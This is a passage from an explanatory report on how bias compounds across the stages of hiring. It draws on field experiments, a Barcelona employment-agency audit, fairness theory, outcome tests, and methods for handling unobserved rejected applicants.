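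The rates also have to follow the same group of people through every stage. If some men skip screening because an employee referred them, they are counted among the interviewees without having passed the first stage, and the product will not match the actual hires. Pooling several positions can also distort the ratios, as it did in the pymetrics records.

Gaps in percentage points do not multiply across stages as ratios do. In the first example, the gap is three points at each stage but only 1.1 points among all applicants, because few people of either sex get the job. The ratio, however, falls from 0.85 at each stage to 0.72 among all applicants. An employer that tracked only percentage points might conclude that the process had become fairer.

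### Field experiments that continued to the job offer

Correspondence studies stop at the callback, but a few field experiments have also sent trained actors to the interviews. *Evidence from Field Experiments in Hiring Shows Substantial Additional Racial Discrimination* (Quillian, Lee and Oliver, 2020) pooled the 12 studies of racial or ethnic discrimination that followed applicants to a job offer, covering more than 13,000 applications. The actors from the majority and minority groups were matched on age, appearance and manner, had equivalent credentials, and rehearsed their interview answers.

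| | Majority applicants' advantage | Minority rate divided by majority rate |
|---|---|---|
| Callbacks, out of all applications | 53% more | 0.65 |
| Job offers, out of all applications | 145% more | 0.41 |
| Job offers, out of those interviewed (implied) | 60% more | 0.63 |

The last row comes from the product rule. Majority applicants got 2.45 times as many offers and 1.534 times as many callbacks, and 2.45 divided by 1.534 is about 1.60. *Racial discrimination in employment today* (2026), a blog post, quotes a passage of the article in which the researchers' direct estimate for this stage is slightly lower, at 1.53. The two figures differ because the researchers averaged each ratio across studies separately, and separate averages need not multiply exactly. By either figure, the gap after the callback is about as large as the gap before it.

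The estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 1.33 to 1.78 for callbacks and 1.68 to 3.57 for job offers. Some accounts give the advantages as 52% and 128%, the figures in a draft, *Meta-Analysis of Field Experiments Shows Significantly More Racial Discrimination in Job Offers* (Quillian, Lee and Oliver, 2018).

The blog post also applies the 2.45 figure to white and Black applicants in the United States, which the data don't support. Of the 15 estimates listed in the draft, nine come from Europe, for groups such as Moroccans in Spain and Pakistanis in Denmark. Only three are for Black Americans, and in those, white applicants got 1.1, 1.5 and 4.9 times as many offers.

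The individual studies show how differently the two stages can combine. These are five of the draft's estimates, converted to the minority's rate divided by the majority's:

| Minority group, country and year of report | Callback | Offer after interview | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, United States, 1991 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Black, United States, 1994 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Hispanic, United States, 1992 | 0.93 | 1.68 | 1.56 |
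| Middle Eastern, Sweden, 2007 | 0.49 | 1.08 | 0.53 |
| Turkish, Denmark, 2008 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

In 13 of the 15 estimates, the gap in offers is larger than the gap in callbacks. In the 1994 study, the callback ratio was above 0.8, but Black applicants received about a fifth as many offers as white applicants. That study covered only 298 applications, so the exact figure is uncertain. In Sweden, the entire measured gap arose before the interview, and minority applicants did slightly better than majority applicants after it.

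An earlier comparison of stages, by Roger Zegers de Beijl in 2000, concluded that discrimination was greatest at the start and then declined. Quillian and colleagues trace this conclusion to the choice of denominator. In their example, 100 matched pairs of applicants ask whether a job is still open. In 20 pairs the employer says yes only to the majority applicant, and in 5 only to the minority applicant, a net gap of 15 pairs. Both applicants get a yes in 40 pairs, and in 10 of those only the majority applicant is then invited to an interview. The gap shrinks from 15% to 10% if both stages are measured against the original 100 pairs, but grows to 25% if the second is measured against the 40 pairs that reached it.

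### Why the first gap does not predict the second

There are good reasons to expect less discrimination after the callback. The most prejudiced employers have already rejected their minority applicants, so the comparison no longer includes those employers. Employers also learn more about each applicant from an interview. This should reduce *statistical discrimination*, which means judging a person by the supposed average of their group for lack of better information.

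Other considerations point the opposite way. A face is usually a clearer sign of race than a name, and meeting someone may provoke a stronger reaction than reading their resume. The decision-maker may also change, for example from a human-resources officer to the team's manager.

Across the 12 studies, the gap after the interview was only weakly correlated with the gap in callbacks (0.21), and with so few studies that correlation is hard to distinguish from zero. A small callback gap is therefore weak evidence that the gap after the interview is also small. The callback gap still partly predicts the overall gap, because the overall gap is the product of the gaps at the two stages. In the draft, the correlation between the callback gap and the overall gap is about 0.57.

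Quillian and colleagues take the result to mean that employers who discriminate a lot early in hiring don't necessarily do so later. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it compares study averages rather than individual employers. An employer that never calls back a minority applicant doesn't show how it would have treated one in an interview.

The actors in these studies usually knew that the purpose was to detect discrimination, and may have performed accordingly. In the draft, the additional gap was larger in studies run by advocacy groups, though the difference could easily be chance. The studies may also understate the problem, because the minority actors had learned to dress and speak much like the majority actors.

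All these experiments measured decisions made before today's screening software, but they suggest what better screening could achieve. If software closed the callback gap completely and interviewers went on as before, the minority's overall ratio would rise from 0.41 to about 0.63, a large improvement but still well below 0.8.

### An audit of a whole process in Barcelona

The actors' experiments say nothing about processes that use software. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, examined one that does, at Barcelona Activa, a city agency that finds candidates for employers. The records cover about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022. Each entry pairs one candidate with one vacancy, so the same person can appear many times. The process has seven stages:

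1. An employer sends in a vacancy.
2. The agency gives it to one of its analysts.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into keywords and filters.
4. The analyst searches TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform whose filters include age and sex.
5. TalentClue returns the profiles that match.
6. The analyst reviews them and draws up a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews people from the shortlist and decides.

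The audit describes the risks at all seven stages but has figures for only some stages. Nobody recorded which keywords or filters the analysts used, or whom the search left out. Neither the agency nor the auditors could see how TalentClue ranks people. Most of the results concern the shortlist, which depends on the analyst as well as the software.

Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. These shares are enough to calculate the overall ratio, by dividing the number of women per man after selection by the number before it:

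$$\frac{49.8/50.2}{51.5/48.5} = 0.93$$

The difference is not statistically significant. But the shortlisting rates for particular kinds of vacancy look quite different:

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
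| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women did as well as men for part-time and low-paid work but worse for full-time and better-paid work. The ratios for mid-salary and full-time vacancies are below 0.8, and neither is likely to be due to chance.

Two explanations could reconcile these gaps with the near-equality in hiring. Employers may have preferred the women on the shortlists, as in the example where 1.40 offsets 0.70. Or women may have made up for the full-time jobs they lost with part-time and low-paid ones, in which case no later stage corrected the gaps and the total combines unlike jobs. Galdón-Clavell does not report hires by salary or working hours, so the audit cannot show which explanation is right. The second fits the other evidence better. Vacancies matched to women had an average minimum salary €1,147 lower than those matched to men, and the salaries were lower for women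 in 15 of 20 sectors.

Some sectors also had large gaps between the search results and the shortlist. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the people matched to vacancies and 14.6% of those shortlisted, a ratio of 0.46 by the same calculation as before. In healthcare, where women were already 70.7% of those matched, their share rose by 4.9 points, a ratio of 1.28. Women's share did not change significantly in 15 of the 20 sectors.

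Gaps compounded more clearly for candidates from other EU countries. The agency shortlisted 5.80% of them and 10.27% of Spanish candidates, a ratio of 0.565. It forwarded 0.200% and 0.518% to employers, a ratio of 0.386. If everyone forwarded had first been shortlisted, the ratio of forwarding rates among shortlisted candidates was about 0.68. The audit had no data on language skills or recognition of foreign qualifications, which might explain part of these gaps. Its figures for people from outside the EU are harder to use because it lists 242 people in that group but reports that 0.077% were forwarded, which would require at least 1,300 entries.

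### Older candidates and the limits of the Barcelona data

The widest gap between men and women was at ages 46 to 55, where the agency shortlisted 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men. Galdón-Clavell reports the ratio of women's rate to men's as 0.77 and calls this a compounded disadvantage. The ratio was 0.94 at ages 16 to 25, 0.87 at 26 to 35 and 0.93 at 36 to 45, so the gap did not grow steadily with age. People aged 46 to 55 had the highest shortlisting rate of any age group, so the low ratio reflects how well men of that age did and does not mean that older women did worse than younger ones.

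No one over 55 appears in the data, although people over 55 make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The audit's summary describes this as exclusion, but its main text says someone may have cut off the data at that age. A data problem seems more likely, because discrimination by analysts or employers could keep older people off shortlists but would hardly prevent all of them from registering over five years.

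The audit also found that the agency shortlisted only 3.51% of the 285 entries for non-binary candidates, compared with 11.89% of those for men, and forwarded none to employers. The low shortlisting rate is a warning sign, though the 285 entries may represent far fewer people. We can conclude little from the fact that none were forwarded, because at the rate for Spanish candidates, only about one or two of 285 would be.

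A more basic problem is that the records contain nothing about candidates' skills or experience, so they cannot show whether the agency treated equally qualified men and women differently. Education may partly explain the gap. The agency shortlisted most groups with higher qualifications about 40% less often than people who had only finished secondary school, and women were the majority in several of those groups. Employers filling basic jobs may have considered these candidates overqualified.

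Other gaps in the data matter too. Sex is missing from 24% of entries. Men's overall shortlisting rate of 11.89% is higher than their rate in any of the three salary bands, so many vacancies must be missing from the salary comparison. The agency does not systematically learn what happens after it sends a shortlist, so the 49.8% figure for hires is less reliable than the shortlisting figures. The significance tests treat entries as independent, although the same person can account for several, so the results are probably less certain than they look.

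The gender gap in shortlisting fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Shortlisting rates halved over the same period, which by itself would have halved the gap in points. Since the gap shrank to a fifth, the ratio between men's and women's rates must also have moved closer to one. The totals for all five years therefore probably overstate the gap at the end of the period.

Galdón-Clavell works at Eticas.ai, a firm that audits algorithms, and the audit used the firm's own method. An EU research project funded the work. The paper recommends continuous monitoring with support from independent evaluators, a service that such firms can sell. This calls for care with the claim that a gap between overall and stage-by-stage results is "the rule, not the exception", since the evidence comes from one agency, but it doesn't justify rejecting the figures.

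### When fairness at each stage makes the whole process fair

Computer scientists have found that whether an employer can check each stage separately and trust the result depends on the definition of fairness. One definition, *equal selection rates*, requires the same share of each group to pass. Another, *equal opportunity*, requires the same share of each group's qualified members to pass.

Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection*, prove that under either definition, fairness at every stage guarantees fairness overall, provided that

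- the rates at each stage are equal among the people who reached that stage, and
- for equal opportunity, "qualified" means the same thing at every stage.

If two groups pass every stage of hiring at equal rates, their overall selection rates are also equal, because the ratio of the overall rates is the product of the stage ratios, which are all 1. Equal overall rates do not imply equal rates at every stage, since a gap favoring one group at one stage can be offset by a gap favoring the other group at another.

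The second condition is easy to break, because the people who screen resumes and the people who conduct interviews often look for different things. Bower and colleagues give the example of someone who would be good at the job but has never had any help with writing a resume. Suppose 100 men and 100 women can do a job equally well:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Can do the job | 100 | 100 |
| Also have a well-written resume, and pass screening | 80 | 50 |
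| Get the job after an interview | 40 | 25 |

Screening passes everyone with a good resume, man or woman, and the interviewers hire half the capable men and half the capable women they meet. Each stage is fair by its own standard, yet a capable woman has a 25% chance of getting the job and a capable man has a 40% chance, a ratio of 0.63. The gap arises because screening passes 50% of capable women and 80% of capable men. To find it, the employer would have to check whether men and women who can do the job pass screening at the same rate.

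Bower and colleagues show that when both stages use the same standard, the ratios between the groups' chances of passing each stage multiply. If qualified minority applicants are 1.1 times as likely as qualified majority applicants to pass screening and 1.2 times as likely to pass the interview, they are 1.32 times as likely to pass both.

The first condition rules out testing each tool separately on the whole applicant pool. An example adapted from *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) shows why. Everyone in group B has a 75% chance of passing a test. In group A, half the members always pass and half have a 50% chance, which also averages 75%. If applicants have to pass the test twice, 56% of group B succeed and 62.5% of group A. The gap arises because the group A members who pass the first time are mostly from the stronger half, so they do better the second time. Trying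 the test on all applicants would miss this, because both groups would pass at the same rate.

Dwork and Ilvento focus mainly on a third definition, under which people who are similar for the purpose of a decision should have similar chances. Suppose two applicants differ enough to justify a 90% chance of passing for one and a 50% chance for the other, a gap of 40 points. If both have to pass two such stages, their chances fall to 81% and 25%, and the gap grows to 56 points, then to 60 after a third stage. The process as a whole exceeds the permitted difference even though each decision stays within it. After many stages, the gap in points shrinks because hardly anyone passes, but the ratio between the two chances keeps growing.

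Cohen, Lipton and Mansour (2019), in *Efficient candidate screening under multiple tests and implications for fairness*, prove that when tests are less accurate for one group than for another, an employer that gives everyone the same number of tests and applies the same decision rule cannot get the same outcomes for both groups.

### What fairness at every stage costs the employer

Requiring fairness at each stage is stricter than requiring it only at the end, so it can make selection less accurate. Blum, Stangl and Vakilian (2022), in *Multi Stage Screening*, study an employer that keeps its existing tests but can change who goes forward after each one. In one example, a test passes all qualified members of group A, 80% of qualified members of group B, and half the unqualified members of both. The employer has two simple ways to give qualified people in both groups equal chances. It can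 advance everyone from B who passes and a random 80% of those from A who pass. It can also advance everyone from A who passes and everyone from B, whatever their result. If the groups are the same size and half of each is qualified, 64% of those who advance under the first policy are qualified, compared with 57% under the second.

Both policies openly use group membership, which may be unlawful. Blum and colleagues find that a policy that ignores group membership can be much worse for the employer. In some cases, the only fair policy of this kind is to skip the tests.

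They also prove that an employer that cares only about the share of interviews spent on qualified people does no worse by making every stage fair than by making only the end result fair. This no longer holds if the employer also wants to avoid losing too many qualified applicants.

In some of Emelianov and colleagues' simulations, the share of good candidates among those selected was up to 1.6 times as high when only the end result had to be fair as when every stage did. (They describe this as a 60% reduction in accuracy from the stricter rule, but a drop from 1.6 to 1 is a reduction of 37.5%.) The two papers are compatible because the employer in Emelianov and colleagues' model has to fill a fixed number of places and so cannot advance fewer people.

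The looser rule also has a drawback. When only the end result was constrained, the groups' selection rates at the first stage sometimes differed by as much as 60 percentage points. The difference was usually smaller when the first stage could not use group membership. These simulations assumed that the employer knew exactly how every characteristic related to being a good candidate, and they used standard datasets on income, credit and reoffending, not hiring records. They therefore show that the first-stage difference can be large, but not how large it would be for a real employer.

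## What can be inferred when only the applicants who pass are observed?

Employers seldom know which applicants could do the job, although the examples in the previous section treated this as known. The technology firms described earlier have no interview result for 197 of the 233 applicants to a typical post, and no record of job performance for at least 231.

Statisticians call it the *selective labels* problem when the outcomes that would show whether a decision was right exist only for people who got a favourable one. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have returned to court. The paper also cites research in which testing lending algorithms on approved borrowers was misleading about their accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

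Missing outcomes for rejected applicants do not affect selection rates, which depend only on who applied and who passed. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) leaves selection rates out of its analysis for that reason. An employer can therefore measure the gap between groups at screening directly, but it cannot observe whether the applicants it rejected deserved to pass.

### How biased screening can make a fair interview look biased

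Suppose that groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, and that ability has the same bell-shaped distribution in both, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Screening measures ability accurately but uses a higher cutoff for B, passing applicants above 0 in A and above 0.5 in B. An interviewer then measures ability just as accurately and hires everyone above 1, whatever their group.

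| | Group A | Group B | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass screening | 500 (50%) | 309 (31%) | 0.62 |
| Average ability of those who pass | 0.80 | 1.14 | – |
| Hired, out of those interviewed | 159 (32%) | 159 (51%) | 1.62 |
| **Hired, out of all who applied** | 15.9% | 15.9% | 1.00 |

The interviewer used the same bar for everybody, but B's interviewees did better because screening had already removed the weaker half-qualified members of B and kept equally weak ones in A. Anyone who saw only the interview records would mistakenly think that the interviewer favoured B.

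The final hiring rates are equal because the 191 members of B with abilities between 0 and 0.5, who were denied an interview, would have failed it anyway. Performance records would not reveal the bias either, since the people hired from each group have an average ability of 1.53. These results depend on the interviewer measuring the same trait as the screening tool, without error, and setting a higher bar.

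Real interviewers make mistakes. Suppose the interviewer's estimate is the applicant's ability plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and the bar is still 1. An applicant of ability $a$ then passes with probability $\Phi(a-1)$, and the share of a group that gets the job is

$$\int_t^{\infty} \varphi(a)\,\Phi(a-1)\,da$$

where $\varphi$ is the bell curve and $t$ is the group's bar at screening, 0 for A and 0.5 for B.

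| What the interviewer measures | A's interviewees hired | B's interviewees hired | A's applicants hired | B's applicants hired | Overall ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability, exactly | 32% | 51% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 1.00 |
| Ability, with error | 42% | 54% | 21.1% | 16.7% | 0.79 |
| Something unrelated | 32% | 32% | 15.9% | 9.8% | 0.62 |

When the interviewer makes errors, B loses jobs because of the screening bias. The interviewer mistakenly hires 44 of A's 191 applicants with abilities between 0 and 0.5, while screening has already rejected B's applicants in that range. The interview figures still seem to favour B, although B now gets about a fifth fewer jobs than A. If the interviewer judges something unrelated to what screening measured, the whole screening gap remains among the hires.

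In this example, those 44 jobs went to people who were not good enough, as an employer could point out, but all of those people were members of A.

### Comparing how well the selected people do

An *outcome test*, which goes back to the economist Gary Becker, checks for bias in a decision by comparing how well the selected members of each group do afterwards. If B's shortlisted candidates pass interviews more often than A's, they probably had to meet a higher standard at screening. In the example with interview errors, 54% of B's interviewees pass and 42% of A's, so the test correctly indicates a higher standard for B. But the same figures could also arise because the interviewer favours B.

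The test's result also depends on which outcome the auditor uses. When the interviewer makes no errors, an auditor who compares the job performance of hires would miss the screening bias entirely. When the interviewer does make errors, B's hires average 1.30 in ability and A's average 1.09, so an auditor with good performance data would detect the bias.

The outcome test has a more serious weakness when the groups differ in ability. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, imagine a lender that approves everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. In one group 71% of borrowers repay, and in the other 64%. The test would suggest that the lender held the first group to a higher standard, although the standard was the same. The result is misleading because the test averages over everyone above the cutoff, when only the repayment rates of people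 close to the cutoff show whether it is biased. Economists call this problem *infra-marginality*.

The same thing can happen in hiring, as *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022), a paper about LinkedIn, also shows. Suppose screening passes everyone with at least a 50% chance of succeeding at interview. Of 100 people who pass from group A, 80 have a 60% chance and 20 have a 90% chance. Of 100 who pass from group B, 20 have a 60% chance and 80 have a 90% chance. On average, 66% of A's shortlist and 84% of B's will then succeed, even though both groups were screened at the same threshold.

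One remedy is to jointly estimate the bar applied to each group and the group's distribution of ability, as *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) did with 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina. Gaebler and Goel object that the data alone cannot determine the answer, which depends on the exact shape the analyst assumes for those distributions.

They propose a simpler test. If a group has a lower selection rate and a higher success rate afterwards, they conclude that it faced a higher bar. In the example with interview errors, B meets both conditions. In the lending example, the group that repaid more often also got more loans, so the test rightly gives no evidence of bias.

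Gaebler and Goel prove that the combined test is correct if the share of people who belong to a given group only rises or only falls as the estimated chance of success increases. This condition is likely to hold when the decision-maker can judge both groups about equally well. They found that it roughly held in data on lending, law students, criminal defendants and police stops, but they did not check hiring.

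Screening tools may well break this condition, because some are less accurate for one group. In the earlier example of a model that had less information about immigrants, 87% of natives and 95% of immigrants passed a lenient cutoff. The natives who passed had an average skill 0.22 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.06 for the immigrants who passed. The combined test would indicate that natives faced a higher bar, although the cutoff was the same for both groups.

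### The Heckman–Siegelman objection to correspondence studies

In 1993 the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman pointed out a difficulty that remains even when researchers send employers equivalent resumes. Employers also care about qualities that a resume doesn't show, and they may believe these qualities vary more in one group than in another.

Suppose an employer calls an applicant back with probability

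$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{x - c - d}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $x$ is the quality of the resume, $c$ is the employer's bar, $d$ is anything the employer deducts because of the applicant's group, and $\sigma$ is the spread of the hidden qualities in that group. Let $d$ be zero for everyone:

| Quality of the resumes | Callback rate if σ = 1 | Callback rate if σ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 below the bar | 15.9% | 21.2% |
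| 1 above the bar | 84.1% | 78.8% |

An applicant with a weak resume passes only by turning out better than the resume suggests, and one with a strong resume fails only by turning out worse. Both are more likely in the group that varies more, so that group can pass more often when resumes are weak and less often when they are strong, even if employers mark neither group down. Researchers usually don't know how their resumes compare with those employers normally receive, so they cannot tell in which direction this difference in variability has biased their results.

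An employer that acts on such a belief still treats people differently because of their group. The objection is that the size and even the direction of the gap depend on the resumes the researchers chose, so the result may not hold for real applicants.

David Neumark's 2012 correction, used in the study of older applicants described earlier, requires resumes that vary in quality. A qualification affects callbacks less when the hidden qualities vary more. If a degree raises the term inside the brackets by 0.5 for one group and 0.4 for the other, and employers value the degree equally in both, then $\sigma$ must be 1.25 times as large in the second group. The researcher can then solve for $d$. The method depends on the assumption of equal value, which the researcher can partly check by using several qualifications, because each should give the same ratio of $\sigma$ between the groups.

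In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, Neumark and Rich (2019) applied the correction to the ten studies they found with suitable data. All 13 estimates for jobs had originally shown significant discrimination, but only six did after the correction, one of them at a weaker standard of significance. All seven estimates for rented housing still showed significant discrimination, perhaps because a landlord needs to know little beyond whether the tenant can pay.

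These are five of the estimates for jobs, in percentage points. A negative figure means fewer callbacks for the first-named group, and an asterisk marks a corrected estimate that could easily be zero.

| Group and country | Original gap | Corrected gap | Spread of hidden qualities, relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish, Belgium | −8.2 | +4.4* | 0.49 |
| Middle Eastern, Sweden | −9.5 | −10.2 | 1.03 |
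| Malay compared with Chinese, Malaysia | −15.2 | +24.4 | 0.11 |
| Pakistani, Canada | −7.3 | −7.6* | 0.97 |
| Black names, United States | −3.0 | −7.0 | 1.26 |

The count of six out of 13 makes the original evidence look weaker than it is. The estimate for Pakistani applicants hardly changed, but it lost significance because its standard error rose from 0.9 to 7.8 points. The estimate for Greek applicants in Canada also lost significance, even though it grew from −3.5 to −16.9. The apparent discrimination against Turkish applicants in Belgium did disappear. The Malaysian result is hard to believe, since a ratio of 0.11 would mean that employers saw almost no hidden variation among Malay graduates. Employers there may instead have valued the same qualifications differently in the two groups, which would violate the method's main assumption.

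### Equal callbacks followed by unequal hiring

We can infer little from even a perfectly measured callback gap about what interviewers do next, as the field experiments with actors showed. Cahuc, Carcillo and colleagues (2019), in *When Correspondence Studies Fail to Detect Hiring Discrimination*, explain how an employer could invite two groups to interview at the same rate and still hire them at different rates.

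In 2016 they sent 3,188 applications for work as receptionists, clerks and cleaners in France. The invented applicants were 20-year-old French citizens without a high-school diploma, with either French or North African names. Private employers called back 4.0% of those with French names and 2.0% of those with North African names. Public employers called back 5.0% and 4.9%. Yet in a survey of recruiters, more than three-quarters expressed at least one discriminatory attitude, with no significant difference between the sectors. (The measure was strict: it counted anyone who did not strongly reject such a statement.)

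To explain the difference, Cahuc and colleagues built a model in which an employer pays for each interview, first invites people from the group it expects to perform better, and then hires the best person it meets. An employer that gains a lot from filling the post, for instance because someone else pays much of the wage, will interview everyone, so there is no gap in callbacks. The group it expects to perform worse can still be at a disadvantage when it decides whom to hire.

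With about 13 applicants per job, the model gives these chances:

| Sector | French interviewee hired | North African interviewee hired | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, everyone interviewed | 9.2% | 6.9% | 0.75 |
| Private, half of North African applicants interviewed | 10.0% | 7.8% | 0.78 |

These hiring figures are calculated from a model rather than observed. The researchers estimated each group's productivity from wages, which may reflect discrimination. The gap after the interview arises because the estimate is lower for North African workers. The model shows that employers can call groups back at equal rates and still hire them at unequal rates, but it does not show that French public employers did so.

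The callback gap still matters a great deal in this model. Multiplying the ratios from the two stages gives an overall ratio of about 0.75 in the public sector and 0.39 in the private sector, so North African applicants do worse overall in the sector with the larger callback gap. Callback rates in the public sector looked equal, but the margin of error is nearly two percentage points either way, so North African applicants could have received a third fewer callbacks. By a rough calculation, the difference between the two sectors' gaps is not quite statistically significant.

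### Reweighting the people who passed

Analysts can estimate the missing results for rejected applicants in several ways. The easiest is to use existing records and give more weight to successful applicants who resemble the rejected ones.

Suppose recruiters interviewed 10 of 100 applicants with a career break and 50 of 100 without one, then hired 3 and 10 of them. The success rate among all interviewees is 13 out of 60, or 22%. To estimate the rate if everyone had been interviewed, the analyst counts each interviewee with a break ten times and each of the others twice, which gives 50 successes out of 200, or 25%. In general, the estimate for $n$ applicants is

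$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{interviewed}} \frac{y_i}{p(x_i)}$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if interviewee $i$ succeeded and 0 otherwise, and $p(x_i)$ is the chance that someone with the same recorded characteristics gets an interview.

This method assumes that interviewees resemble the rejected people with the same recorded characteristics. If recruiters chose the ten applicants with career breaks for their excellent cover letters, the other 90 would have done worse. Li and colleagues, who used the method at the Fortune 500 company, argue that the assumption is reasonable there. The company's software reduced applications to a fixed set of fields, and recruiters generally saw no cover letters and never met the applicants. But recruiters could see which university someone had attended, while the researchers had only broad indicators such as its rank.

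Every kind of applicant must also have had some chance of passing. This condition holds when recruiters are inconsistent, but not when software applies a fixed cutoff, because no one below the cutoff can pass. The more consistently a tool applies its rule, the less we can learn from its records about the people it wrongly rejects.

Another option is to train a model to predict the missing outcomes, but it needs similar assumptions if its training data include only people who passed. Some developers instead count everyone who had no interview as a failure, which assumes the recruiter was right to reject them. Li and colleagues cite research finding that this tends to produce more bias against racial minorities.

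### Comparing lenient and strict screeners

If an employer assigns applications to recruiters at random, differences between recruiters work like an experiment. Suppose that of every 1,000 applications, lenient recruiters pass 80, leading to 8 hires, and strict recruiters pass 40, leading to 5. The 40 extra interviews went to borderline applicants and produced 3 extra hires, a success rate of 7.5%. If the same calculation gives 7.5% for group A and 15% for group B, recruiters were demanding more of B. The method avoids the infra-marginality problem because it isolates applicants near the threshold.

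The method makes three assumptions:

- Lenient and strict recruiters receive similar applicants.
- The choice of recruiter affects hiring only by deciding who gets an interview.
- A lenient recruiter would pass anyone whom a strict one passes.

Li and colleagues found that a recruiter's leniency was unrelated to applicants' race, sex or education, and that strict and lenient recruiters seemed to rank applicants similarly. Among borderline applicants, those who scored high on the model with an exploration bonus were more likely to be hired, and more likely to be Black or Hispanic, than those who scored low.

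A single piece of software with one cutoff has no more lenient version to compare it with. But it stores scores, so an employer can compare the later success of applicants from each group who only just passed. Neither this comparison nor one between lenient and strict screeners reveals anything about applicants far below the cutoff.

### Admitting some rejected applicants at random

An employer can get direct evidence about the people a tool rejects by interviewing a random sample of them, as Bana recommends. The analyst then knows each person's chance of an interview and does not have to assume that the records contain everything recruiters considered. Interviewers should not know who came from the sample, or they may judge those people more harshly.

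A study can estimate how many good candidates a model scores below its threshold only if the sample includes applicants from below the threshold. Cowgill randomised interviews only among applicants above it, so the experiment could not produce that estimate.

The main obstacle is the sample size required. An employer would need to interview about 680 rejected applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 10% and 15%. It can reduce the number of interviews by sampling more heavily just below the cutoff, where mistakes are most likely, and weighting the results accordingly. But it can learn how these people perform at work only if it hires some of them.

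Tracking rejected applicants' later careers, as *A Brave New World of Hiring* did, costs less but relies on other employers' judgment.

### Running people through the stored model

A vendor that keeps its models and applicants' data can rerun the screening with a different cutoff, a changed resume or, as with the pymetrics applicants, a job that someone never applied for. This fills in missing screening decisions, including those for applicants whom an earlier filter removed.

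It does not fill in missing interviews or job performance, so the analyst still needs one of the methods above for those.

Rerunning also assumes that the stored version made the original decisions and that it received the same inputs. Both assumptions are doubtful if an employer uses an outside company's language model, which may have changed since.

### Who counts as an applicant?

Every selection rate depends on who is in the denominator. In this invented example, the tool passes one-fifth of both the men and the women who complete its test:

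| | Men | Women | Women's shortlisting rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the advertisement | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.53 |
| Applied | 1,000 | 600 | 0.88 |
| Completed the test | 800 | 420 | 1.00 |
| Shortlisted | 160 | 84 | – |

The ratio among people who completed the test is the right one for judging how the tool scores them. The ratio among applicants also captures any effect the test has on who gives up, as with recorded interviews. The ratio among everyone who saw the advertisement includes people who were not interested in the job or not qualified for it, so it reflects many factors the employer does not control.

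Selection remains even with a later denominator, because applicants have already selected themselves. Suppose men apply if their ability is above 0, while women, perhaps because they expect worse treatment, apply only if theirs is above 0.5. A fair tool that passes anyone with ability above 1 would then pass 32% of the men and 51% of the women, as the interviewer did in the first example.

### Applicants whose group is unknown

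Many applicants do not state their race or sex. Suppose 125 of 500 men and 60 of 300 women passed, so the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.80. Another 200 applicants did not state their sex, and 50 of them passed. If those 50 were all women and the other 150 were all men, the ratio for all applicants would be 1.63. If the 50 were men and the 150 were women, it would be 0.42. Neither extreme is likely, but the employer cannot rule out either from the records alone.

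Analysts usually leave out applicants who don't state their group, which assumes that within each group, those who state it pass at the same rate as those who don't. Readers cannot always tell how a study handled these applicants. The records that Li and colleagues used had a "not disclosed" option for race, yet the published shares of Black, Hispanic, Asian and white applicants sum to 100%, so any applicants who chose that option must have been left out or counted in one of the four groups.

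Guessing a person's group from their name introduces errors that usually make gaps look smaller. Suppose two equally large groups have pass rates of 30% and 20%, a ratio of 0.67. If the guess is wrong for a random fifth of each group, the measured rates are 28% and 22%, and the ratio rises to 0.79.

It also matters when the employer asks applicants their race. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply and the employer hires 50 from each. On the application form, 80% of the first group and 50% of the second state their race, but everyone states it once hired. Dividing recorded hires by recorded applicants gives 6.25% for the first group and 10% for the second, although the true hiring rate is 5% for both. The employer can avoid this error by using only the answers from the application form at every stage.

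## Do human review and balanced shortlists change who is hired?

An employer worried about a biased screening tool can have a person review its recommendations, require the shortlist to include enough people from each group, or hide applicants' names. Each safeguard is meant to change who gets an interview, so its effect on hiring depends on how people respond afterwards. In a large experiment on race, reviewers mostly followed biased advice. The people hired from a balanced shortlist are usually a less balanced group than the shortlist, even when the interviewers are unbiased.

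### Reviewing a biased model's advice

Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan, who had earlier tested embedding models for bias, also studied the people who receive such models' advice. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) describes their experiment, in which 528 people in the United States, recruited online, read a job description and five resumes and had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men, and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian men with equally strong work histories. The fifth was unqualified, included to help disguise the study's purpose and to identify participants who were not paying attention. Names and memberships, such as a post in an Asian student union, signalled race. Eight of the 16 jobs, such as nurse practitioner, paid $110,000 to $135,000, and the other eight, such as housekeeper, paid $30,000 to $35,000.

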